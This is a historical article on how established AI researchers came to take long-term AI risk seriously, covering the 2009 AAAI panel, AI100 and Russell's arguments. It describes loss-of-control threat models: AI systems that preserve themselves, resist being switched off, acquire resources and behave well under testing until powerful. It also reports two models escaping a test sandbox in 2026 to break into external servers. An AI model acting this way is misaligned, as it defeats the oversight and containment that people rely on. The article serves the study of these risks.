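# Senior AI researchers who took long-term AI risk seriously, 2014–2017

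## How AI researchers regarded long-term risk before 2014

Between 2014 and 2017 several established researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publicly backed research on whether the technology might one day escape human control. They included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University. The worry was decades old, but most of their colleagues had left it to philosophers, futurists and novelists. The three also disagreed with one another. Russell came to argue that the field's basic aim was mistaken, while Dietterich and Horvitz thought catastrophe unlikely but still wanted people to study it.

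Long-term AI risk is the possibility that AI systems much more capable than today's escape human control or pursue harmful objectives, with consequences that could include human extinction. An objective, or utility function, is the quantity a system is built to maximise, such as a chess program's estimated chance of winning. Value alignment means making that objective match what people want. This is difficult because a system can maximise exactly the quantity its designers specified and still produce an outcome they would never have chosen.

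A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every intellectual task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The statistician I. J. Good hypothesised an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would improve one another at an accelerating rate. An insider is someone with a recognised record of published AI research and standing in the field's institutions, and an outsider is someone who lacks one or both, regardless of how good their arguments are.

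### Who had made the argument

Some of the earliest statements about long-term AI risk came from people whom computer scientists respect. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which collects early versions of the idea, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), quotes Turing's conclusion that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

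Good, who held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, until human intelligence "would be left far behind" (quoted in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*). The argument does not establish how fast this would happen or whether it would continue, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

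Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he added that it would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. By 1970 he wanted an association to study the question and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He had also doubted that switching the machine off would work. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that the machine might recommend who should operate it, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots.

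In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher without a university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its stated mission was at first to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and later to reduce the danger from unfriendly AI. According to Timelines Wiki, work on long-term AI risk in those years had close ties to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

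In MIRI's sober statement of the case, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) located the danger in an AI's indifference to people and dismissed robot rebellion as science fiction. They argued that a sufficiently capable system, whatever its objective, would have other uses for the energy and materials that humans need to survive. Testing might not reveal the problem, because an unsafe system might behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to. They admitted that nobody knew how to build human-level AI and that it might not arrive within decades. They also conceded that diminishing returns would work against self-improvement, the weak point in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, but still expected the explosion to be fast. They proposed building systems whose objectives were benevolent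 from the start and stayed so as the systems rewrote themselves. They doubted that programmers could write human values down as a fixed list, and suggested that a system might have to learn them by observing people and asking them questions.

For the claim about resources they relied on Steve Omohundro, whose background was quite different. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) asked what else a system with any goal would tend to do. He argued that it would model its own workings and improve them, since a better system reaches the goal more often. Self-improvement would push it to make its goals explicit as a utility function. It would then protect that function from modification, because a system with an altered function would no longer serve the original goal. It would also resist damage to itself and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and held that they would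 appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them. He allowed for exceptional systems that would try to change their own utility functions.

Omohundro had the research record of an insider, but he made this argument among outsiders. His account of his career, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, lists a computer science professorship at the University of Illinois, a programming language for parallel computers, and research on fast learning algorithms, lip reading and image search. He published his argument at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, outside the field's main venues, and the Singularity Institute interviewed him in October 2007, according to his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009).

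Bostrom had a university post, but in philosophy. His 2003 paper contains the often-repeated example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts first the earth and then parts of space into factories. The example was meant to show that intelligence does not correct a silly goal. Bostrom reasoned that a system judges every option, including changing its goal, by the goal it has now. A system that maximises paperclips would therefore keep doing so, and a friendly one would stay friendly, which is why he put so much weight on getting the first goal right. He still thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and "as soon as possible", because it could help against other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

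The field's main learned society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also gave some attention to such concerns, which further blurred the line between insiders and outsiders. In 1987 its journal, *AI Magazine*, printed an article in which Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term machine ethics and warned that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it. In 2005 the society held a symposium on machine ethics. Timelines Wiki lists both. They suggest that at least some people inside the field knew of the subject, although neither amounted to a research programme on loss of control.

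### Russell's explanation of the neglect

On 28 February 2014 Russell gave his own explanation to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking into the social effects of AI research. Alexander Berger, a GiveWell analyst, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, took part. GiveWell published notes on his main points, not a transcript, as *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), so the wording is at least partly GiveWell's.

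Russell's first reason was that the subject did not look serious. For years, harm from highly advanced machines had been a topic for science fiction and for a fringe of the AI community "usually lacking strong technical credentials". Some researchers still considered it less than serious in 2014, although concern had risen in other groups. Whatever its merits, a topic with that reputation is a poor choice for a young scientist who needs a job. The description of the fringe fits Yudkowsky well enough but not Omohundro, an exception that the word "usually" in the notes allows for.

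Russell also described AI experts as defensive. They had put their careers into the benefits that better systems might bring, and they sometimes took talk of danger as an attack on the field by people afraid of technology. Russell thought they had misjudged the trade-off. He argued that deploying advanced AI recklessly would bring none of its enormous benefits, and he compared it with nuclear power, which society tolerates only when it appears safe. The charge of technophobia also fit poorly with the people who had made the argument, since Good and Bostrom both wanted superintelligence early and MIRI had set out to build it.

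Another explanation, probably an important one, is that most experts worked on problems relevant to the near future and would have had to take time from existing projects to study abstract dangers. Financial incentives also favored near-term work. Russell told GiveWell that a company or even a single researcher could gain billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in an algorithm. There was no comparable reward for showing that a system nobody had yet built might be unsafe.

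The international AI community was large and fragmented, and no single organisation issued guidelines on ethics or good practice in designing highly intelligent systems. AAAI had convened a panel that touched on the risks a few years earlier, but according to Russell's summary, the panel mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to be a present concern.

Russell thought the decisive obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, an agreed way to turn the worry into problems that computer scientists could solve. The notes give an example of the difficulty. Training a machine with rewards, as in reinforcement learning, does not avoid the problem of writing down a utility function that captures what people want. The trainer must still define when the machine receives a reward, and that definition can go wrong in the same way as the utility function. Russell said that Bostrom's paperclip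 argument applied to both.

Russell thought funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or from the US National Science Foundation was "conceivable but unlikely" until a framework existed. He proposed starting with a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, followed by a few years of work to publish a framework and obtain some first results. Government funders might then support a full programme.

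All this is the testimony of one participant, Russell, who had already taken a side. He sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge-affiliated group that was trying to make the subject a technical one. The only direct evidence he offered about his colleagues' attitudes came from a single workshop, "The Big Picture", which he had run some fifteen years earlier, in the late 1990s. It left him with the impression that most people in the field did not care to discuss the long-term effects of major advances.

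His list also covers only reasons why researchers might never have examined the argument, and omits the possibility that some had examined it and found it weak. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine-learning researcher, raised such an objection in a January 2015 interview, which Brundage (2015) quotes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. Computers would then become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but go no further. He called this a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to do more than make informed guesses. It is still an objection to the argument itself, which embarrassment or a lack of time doesn't explain.

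### The public wave of 2014

Within months of the GiveWell conversation, the subject had a mass audience. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, combined his earlier ideas into one argument. He held that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a very capable system need not have humane aims. He also argued, much as Omohundro had, that a wide range of final goals would give a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Bostrom concluded that the outcome was likely to be bad unless designers took great care over the goal. He was much less definite about dates, and saw a "fairly sizeable chance" of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended the book. Brundage, reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, judged it by far the best work on the subject to date but complained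 that it offered few concrete suggestions for acting on its concerns.

Stephen Hawking drew still more attention. He wrote in *The Huffington Post*, with Russell and the physicists Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and that "it might also be the last". In December he told the BBC that AIs would supersede humans. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) reports both statements and points out that Turing had used the word "superseded" in 1951.

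Much of the resulting argument took place between people who did not work on AI. In November the website Edge.org ran a conversation called "The Myth of AI", in which the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why intelligent robots should want to depose their masters. He thought the fear projected the psychology of dominant males onto machines. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* replied that nobody at MIRI expected machines to crave power, but that taking control of resources would serve almost any goal, even calculating digits of pi. Pinker had argued against the robot rebellion seen in films, which Yudkowsky and his colleagues had set aside in 2010.

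Russell was an AI researcher and had signed his name next to Hawking's, but newspapers and magazines tended to present the debate as one between famous amateurs and experts. *Popular Science* ran its interview with Bengio under the headline "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better".

### Russell, Horvitz and Dietterich

In 2014 Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and also held a chair in engineering there. He and Peter Norvig had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, then in its third edition. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had cited the textbook in 2010 as evidence of progress in AI. Much of Russell's research concerned how machines with limited computing power can make rational decisions. He had also worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the objective behind the behaviour it observes,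 and which later mattered to his proposals on value alignment.

Horvitz came to AI with a medical degree and became known for work on how computers should reason and act when information is uncertain and time is short. He spent most of his career at Microsoft Research and was president of AAAI when it convened the panel that Russell mentioned. When GiveWell asked Russell whom else to consult, he named Horvitz first. His list also included the computer scientists Bart Selman and Murray Shanahan and one philosopher, Bostrom.

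Dietterich was a senior figure in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data. He was known for methods that combine many learned models into a single, more accurate predictor, and for work on reinforcement learning. He became president of AAAI in 2014, the same year the argument reached the newspapers.

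## The AAAI panel of 2008–09 and the studies that followed it

In 2008 Horvitz, then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI on society and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In his summary for GiveWell, Russell said the panel had mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. This summary is fair but incomplete. The panellists doubted that machines would escape human control on a large scale, but they published little of their reasoning and also asked for research that might have tested that doubt.

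### Charge, members and meeting

AAAI asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence in various ways, and to respond to concerns about loss of human control. The charge mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and the writings of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author who had predicted a "singularity", the point at which computers outthink people. The same paragraph mentioned films about rebellious machines and Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. The panellists were to address "the myths and potential realities" of such anxieties and consider whether the field needed research guidelines, or policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave.

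The panel had 25 members, including its two chairs. The members included Dietterich, as well as Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who both later became prominent opponents of alarm about superintelligence. Others were Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, who worked on self-driving cars. Russell was not a member, nor were Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had written the most careful recent versions of the argument. The panel therefore consisted of insiders judging a concern that had come largely from outside the field.

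The members divided into three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, led the one that dealt with long-term AI risk, whose topics were the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led a second on disruptive advances, which came to focus on the shorter term. David Waltz of Columbia University led a third on ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI names nineteen people who attended, among them Dietterich and Ng but not Etzioni.

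Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they chose the site mainly because it was a fabulous place to think, but also for its symbolism. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to produce a report as crisp and easy for the public to digest as the 1975 report.

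The chairs wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists of 1975 had needed to respond urgently to a new ability to modify genes, and had met soon after a moratorium on the research. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts. The chairs mentioned the book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. The contrast with 1975 is the closest thing to a reason for calm in their report, and it depended on AI continuing to progress slowly.

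### The interim report of August 2009

In an interim report published in August 2009, the chairs recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They did not describe a vote or give a probability or date for any of these outcomes, so it is hard to tell how strong the skepticism was or how many members shared it.

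Horvitz and Selman traced the worry to lay people, novelists and futurists. They put Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who looked forward to the singularity as a kind of utopia, at one extreme, and novels and films in which people lose control of robots at the other. They thought both visions frightened people because they involved radical change, often through loss of control. Panel members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the interim report contains no reply to the arguments that Omohundro and Bostrom had published by then. The chairs did not argue, as a sceptic could, that a system with the drives Omohundro described is centuries away or that designers would easily suppress those drives.

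McAllester's subgroup nevertheless suggested outreach to people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It said scientists should share their reasons for being comfortable, explain how AI could improve human life, and return attention to shorter-term challenges that people could act on. The chairs did not set out those reasons, so a reader in 2009 would have learned only that the experts were comfortable.

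The same subgroup agreed that more research would be valuable on methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, so as to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system here means establishing, by proof if possible, that its behaviour will stay within stated limits. Some panellists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a clearer account of the forms that accelerating machine intelligence might take. They expected technical work to improve understanding of how likely such events were and how dangerous each variant would be. If researchers still had to define the event before they could estimate its likelihood, they had a weak basis for following the advice on outreach and assuring the public that the likelihood was low.

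The other two subgroups dealt with nearer-term issues. Tambe's subgroup considered privacy, smoother transfers of control between people and machines, and programs that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also considered malicious software that might learn about its victims over a long period and then secretly act against them. The chairs knew of no such attack, but reported a shared sense that researchers should work on defences before evidence of one appeared. Waltz's subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, such as in choosing a medical treatment or a military target, and what it would mean for machines to display feelings they did not have.

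The panel's treatment of malicious software shows that its members did not object in principle to preparing for harms that had never happened. They presumably treated malware differently from an intelligence explosion because they could easily imagine how such malware would come about.

McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on long-term outcomes, was less sceptical than its report. In *The Singularity*, a blog post from July 2009, Lance (2009), a computer scientist who knew several panellists, related a conversation with him about the singularity. McAllester declined to give a date but said that it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. The panel overall doubted that it would happen. He expected that computers would first become easy to converse with, and that one would later improve itself and the improved version would do the same again. This repeated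 self-improvement is essentially Good's intelligence explosion. Lance disagreed with him, arguing that people think in ways computers never can. In Lance's account, McAllester did not say whether the singularity would be harmful.

### Publicity and the missing final report

Horvitz and Selman presented the study on 15 July 2009 in Pasadena at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's largest meetings. The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Dietterich and Mitchell among the speakers, along with the subgroup chairs Tambe and Waltz. It does not list McAllester, who chaired the long-term subgroup, though his absence may only reflect who could travel.

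Eleven days later the *New York Times* put the panel on its front page under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The article began with computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. Further down, it reported that those at Asilomar had generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet, which was nearly the opposite of what the headline suggested. Lance thought the piece read like bad science fiction. Horvitz, who had commissioned the study, was dismissive of people who expected a singularity. He told the newspaper that "technologists are replacing religion" and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. In Slashdot's *Scientists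 Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), a contributor to the technology site picked out the remark as the best line in the article.

The final report seems never to have appeared. Springer reprinted the interim report three years later in a collection on the singularity, as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Its abstract still stated that the final report "has not yet been issued". AAAI's page on the panel links to the interim report, the slides from Pasadena and the newspaper article, but no later document. In his 2014 account, Horvitz referred to the study as finished and mentioned no final report. The chairs had wanted something as useful as the biologists' report of 1975, but they left a summary by two people of what 25 had discussed, which is one reason to be careful about treating its wording as the considered view of the field.

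The Springer collection printed two comments after the reprint. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the panel's conclusions reflected disappointment that AI had not had its long-awaited breakthrough. He argued that researchers naturally judged the future by the narrow systems they had, but that a breakthrough might still come fairly soon. He saw promise in deep learning, which uses many-layered networks loosely modelled on the brain. He wanted the field to assume for the sake of argument that human-level machines were possible and to ask how long people would be able to control their development. He wrote that dismissing such scenarios might prove a historic mistake. Vinge was more favourable to the panel. He agreed that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought that this and continued discussion were the most important measures for a good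 outcome.

### Selman's account of what changed

Selman later described the panel in *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The slides probably date from January 2015, though this is only an inference. FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and most speakers posted their talks afterwards (Future of Life Institute, *AI conference*, 2015). Selman also writes of a change "5 years later" than the panel. At least two other members of the panel, Boden and Dietterich, were at the conference, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*.

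Selman, a co-chair of the panel, summarised the general feeling in 2009 as being that developments in AI needed careful study but no urgent action. He added in brackets that the warnings had come from outside AI, and that people felt they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This is direct testimony about how insiders received outsiders' arguments, but it does not quite establish that the panellists discounted the warnings because of who made them. Selman only places the two facts side by side, and the warnings could have seemed exaggerated on their merits.

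Selman wrote that by the time of the slides, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He gave no survey or count, and as a co-chair who had become more concerned himself, he may have noticed like-minded colleagues more readily. In his account, the main cause was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of attempts. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search, planning and learning from rewards on the assumption that something else would supply the machine with a description of its surroundings, but nothing could do that well. Selman described even Stanley, the self-driving car Thrun had worked on in 2005, as driving around "blind". Once systems could see and hear, researchers could connect them to decades of existing techniques, so progress in perception might quickly lead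 to progress elsewhere.

Selman gave several further causes. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had abandoned them before these became available. Hardly anyone had predicted their success. Data from large numbers of ordinary people helped machines learn human concepts, and companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were using engineering teams on a scale new to the field. Selman still listed serious unknowns, above all common sense. In one example, which he credited to Etzioni, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and a program has to work out that "it" means the table.

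The chairs had distinguished their meeting from the biologists' mainly by the gentle pace of AI. Selman now thought the pace was anything but gentle, and if he is right, the main reason for calm in 2009 no longer held. He still contrasted AI with the DNA experiments of 1975, because those had posed immediate risks that physical containment largely dealt with, while AI had no such simple remedy. He suggested that the community might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomous systems that driverless cars require. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable constraints on behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system. Provable constraints were close to the verification research that the panel had requested when it still thought loss of control unlikely.

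He attributes the change of opinion to laboratory results and does not mention anyone being persuaded by a respected colleague or a philosopher, which also matters for any claim about the influence of insiders.

### The One Hundred Year Study

The panel's most lasting product was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University. In a framing memo of the same title, Horvitz (2014) wrote that many of the panel's questions "would not be easy to address in a single setting". He wanted a programme that would return to them for a century. He proposed it to colleagues at Stanford in early 2014, before the subject reached a mass audience later that year, and the university accepted the proposal in June. The project launched in December 2014, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). A standing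 committee runs it and recruits a new study panel every five years to assess the field and publish a report.

Horvitz proposed eighteen topics, two of which concerned control. Under "Safety and autonomy" he asked how researchers could specify and verify safe behaviour, including in situations the designers had not foreseen, and whether a system could detect that it had too little knowledge to act and then ask a person for help. Under "Loss of control of AI systems" he asked whether a superintelligence that acts against human wishes was possible, how it might arise, and what people could do to make it less likely. Five years earlier, in 2009, the subgroup had suggested telling people that such outcomes were improbable.

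He had changed his mind since 2009 about what the field should study, but the memo contains no sign that he now thought catastrophe likely. He allowed that studies might reduce anxiety "by showing the infeasibility of concerning outcomes", and thought anxieties deserved attention even if they were unwarranted. He expected the harm from delays in using beneficial AI to keep outweighing the concerns, since slow adoption in medicine and transport led to deaths. He also asked whether fear of losing control might slow or shut down important research.

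Grosz, who had served on the panel, became the first chair of AI100's standing committee, and three of its six other members, Horvitz, Mitchell and Alan Mackworth, had also been on the panel. She restated the panel's findings at IJCAI in 2015, in her slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz, 2015). The interim report had recorded overall scepticism and the "overall comfort of scientists", but she listed differences of opinion within the AI community about loss of control and about dystopian and utopian futures. She also cited deep learning, which the interim report does not mention, as an example of a technical surprise. Some of this looks like hindsight, but McAllester's remarks from 2009 support her point that insiders disagreed. She also asked one group in the audience to identify a costly or catastrophic outcome of deployed AI and ways the field could make it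 less likely.

The first AI100 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, another member of the 2009 panel, chaired the group that wrote it. According to Grosz and Stone, the group examined eight domains of human activity in which AI was already beginning to affect urban life. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a paper on priorities for AI research and policy, names Etzioni and Sarit Kraus, two more of the 2009 panellists, among the report's authors in its reference list. The report's subject put it much nearer to the work of Tambe's subgroup than to McAllester's, since a study of city life by 2030 has little occasion to examine superintelligence, which had its own subgroup in 2009. In emphasis, the 2016 group followed the panel's advice to concentrate on shorter-term challenges more closely than it followed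 Horvitz's memo.

The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, followed in 2021, with Craig Boutilier of the 2009 panel among its authors. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which administers AI100, summarized the report in *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*. According to that summary, the field had reached a turning point, and people needed to attend to everyday uses of AI and to its abuse. The focus was again mainly on what existing systems do and how people misuse them.

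Michael Wooldridge of Oxford led the third study. Its report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026 and runs to 127 pages, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Smith's summary, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), gives twelve main conclusions. One is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while existing ethical concerns need more attention than ever. Another is that cybersecurity is a major area of risk. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman had applied the label science fiction to fears that the experts did not share.

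Infobae's article on the report also describes a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models, without being ordered to, left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is a clear case of the unexpected behaviour that the 2009 panel's members had wanted researchers to learn to prevent, though it falls well short of the large-scale loss of control that the panel doubted.

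Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announced a talk on the third report in which Wooldridge would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why the field's insiders had underestimated how far they could get by scaling up the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Selman had described a similar surprise over neural networks a decade earlier. Both errors count against treating experts' lack of concern as strong evidence about what AI will be able to do in twenty years, though neither proves that the sceptics of 2009 were wrong about superintelligence.

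AAAI itself returned to the format of a presidential panel in 2025, this time to study the future of AI research.

### Dismissal or permission

The 2009 panel's published words support the view that it dismissed long-term AI risk. The members called the radical outcomes unlikely, suggested that scientists reassure the public, and recommended a return to shorter-term work. Their chairs presented the concern as a product of popular culture and did not engage in print with the best arguments for it. Russell's summary for GiveWell fits this reading.

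The other reading is that the panel made the risk a permissible subject for a learned society. The evidence for this is mostly what people did afterwards. A sitting president of AAAI had put loss of control on the society's agenda and persuaded two dozen leading researchers to spend months on it and related questions, and a researcher who raised the topic after 2009 could point to that. FLI's open letter of January 2015 cites the panel, and AI100 traces its origin to it. Still, the main source of evidence for this influence is Horvitz, who led the panel and proposed AI100. He might well have proposed a long study without the panel, since his interest in the subject came before both.

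The AAAI panel made long-term AI risk a safer topic for people whose reputations were already secure, but it created no funding and no technical programme on loss of control. Five years after the Asilomar meeting, Russell still gave the subject's poor reputation as a reason for its neglect.

An IJCAI panel in August 2013 is a fair measure of how far that had gone. Russell chaired the panel, which was titled "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, lists the others in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. They were Thrun; Henry Kautz, AAAI's president from 2010 to 2012; and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. She remembered about 45 minutes of discussion as "intense but cordial". The 25 people AAAI had assembled four years earlier to judge such concerns included nobody from Bostrom's institute.

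## Stuart Russell's case to his own field, 2013–2017

Russell took the question in the title of his IJCAI panel from David Lodge's novel *Small World*. In the book, a young scholar asks a panel of famous literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The question dismays the theorists, who have thought mainly about defeating one another. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that it struck him that AI researchers could be asked "What if you succeed?" and would be just as unprepared. In 1995, he and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook with a version of the question, but reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he was convinced that the question belonged in mainstream AI and was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

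### Beijing, Dulwich and the Hawking article

The panel met in Beijing on Friday 9 August 2013, according to an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI, 2013). Russell began his slides, *The Future of AI*, with reasons for doing AI that few in the hall would have disputed. Researchers want to create intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and they believe they can succeed. He then wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history, and on the next slide added that it might be the last. In the other slides he asked what the best and worst plausible cases were, whether researchers could affect the outcome, and what they should do now, but he gave no argument for expecting the worst case.

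The speakers had feared a small audience because no contributed talks followed and people might have left to see the city. Bryson found the hall full, fuller than for many plenary sessions, and concluded that the field cared about the topic. A full hall is evidence of curiosity, though, and the panellists disagreed about whether humanity ever really faces threats to its existence. One optimist pointed out that past catastrophes had destroyed only particular groups, and Bryson answered that groups were getting bigger. When someone asked what the speakers recommended, Russell, as she remembered it, wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as biological weapons scientists had under President Nixon, and to do better than the physicists had. He also resisted her calling the subject AI ethics.

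In November Russell spoke at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London to an audience of mostly retired people without scientific training. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction, a cure for ageing and a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and chose superintelligent AI. He then asked the audience to imagine a message from aliens announcing their arrival in thirty to fifty years. He thought people would panic, yet they hardly reacted to the prospect of superintelligence. The comparison is effective, but it assumes what his critics disputed, because the aliens give an arrival date and nobody had one for superintelligence.

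In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls his talk to pensioners in Dulwich the first time he tried out his ideas in public, and he traces the sentence about the biggest event in history to that talk. But both halves of the sentence were already on the slides he had shown colleagues in Beijing three months earlier.

The sentence reached a much larger public through an article about a film. In *Transcendence*, released in April 2014, activists who fear superintelligent AI shoot a Berkeley AI professor, played by Johnny Depp. Russell, himself a Berkeley AI professor, shrank in his seat as he watched it in a Boston cinema. He wrote the article with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek. It appeared in *The Huffington Post* on 19 April and in *The Independent* on 1 May, as Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell later wrote that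 from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his species.

Hawking and his co-authors wrote that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. They imagined machines that outsmart financial markets and develop weapons people cannot understand. They argued that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it. They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes, including MIRI and FHI, was doing serious research on the question. But a sceptical AI researcher would have found a warning signed by three physicists, with no explanation of why a very capable machine would do anything its makers disliked. *The Independent* put only Hawking's name in the headline, which cannot have helped Russell address AI researchers as a colleague.

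### The argument of November 2014

Russell explained the mechanism seven months later, in reply to an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) accused the technology world of presenting useful algorithms as part of a religious story about machines that replace people. He summed up the position of Hawking and Musk as "They must be stopped", although the April article had asked only for research. Edge.org invited comments of up to 500 words, and Russell titled his "Of Myths and Moonshine". He agreed that many arguments for alarm were poor, especially those that extrapolated from the growth of computing power or imagined machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. But he complained that Lanier's other commentators were answering these arguments and ignoring those of Omohundro and Bostrom.

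He started from the field's own account of a good decision. For each available action, the machine estimates how probable each outcome is, multiplies that probability by the number its utility function gives the outcome and adds up the results. This sum is the action's expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action × utility of the outcome)

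The machine takes the action with the highest sum. Progress in AI means finding such actions more reliably, in more complicated situations and further into the future, and none of this requires consciousness or malice.

Russell then added two premises, which FHI reproduced in full. The first is that the utility function may not match human values, which are "(at best) very difficult to pin down". The second, which Omohundro had already argued, is that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Russell needed both premises, because each is fairly harmless without the other. A bad utility function is an ordinary engineering fault if people can always switch the machine off and correct it, and a machine that protects itself is protecting something people want if its utility function is right. But when the function is wrong and the machine is also good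 at preventing interference, people may not get a second attempt at specifying the function.

### What happens to a variable the designer leaves out

In the comment, Russell also made a technical point that anyone who had worked on optimisation would recognise. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it optimises over will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

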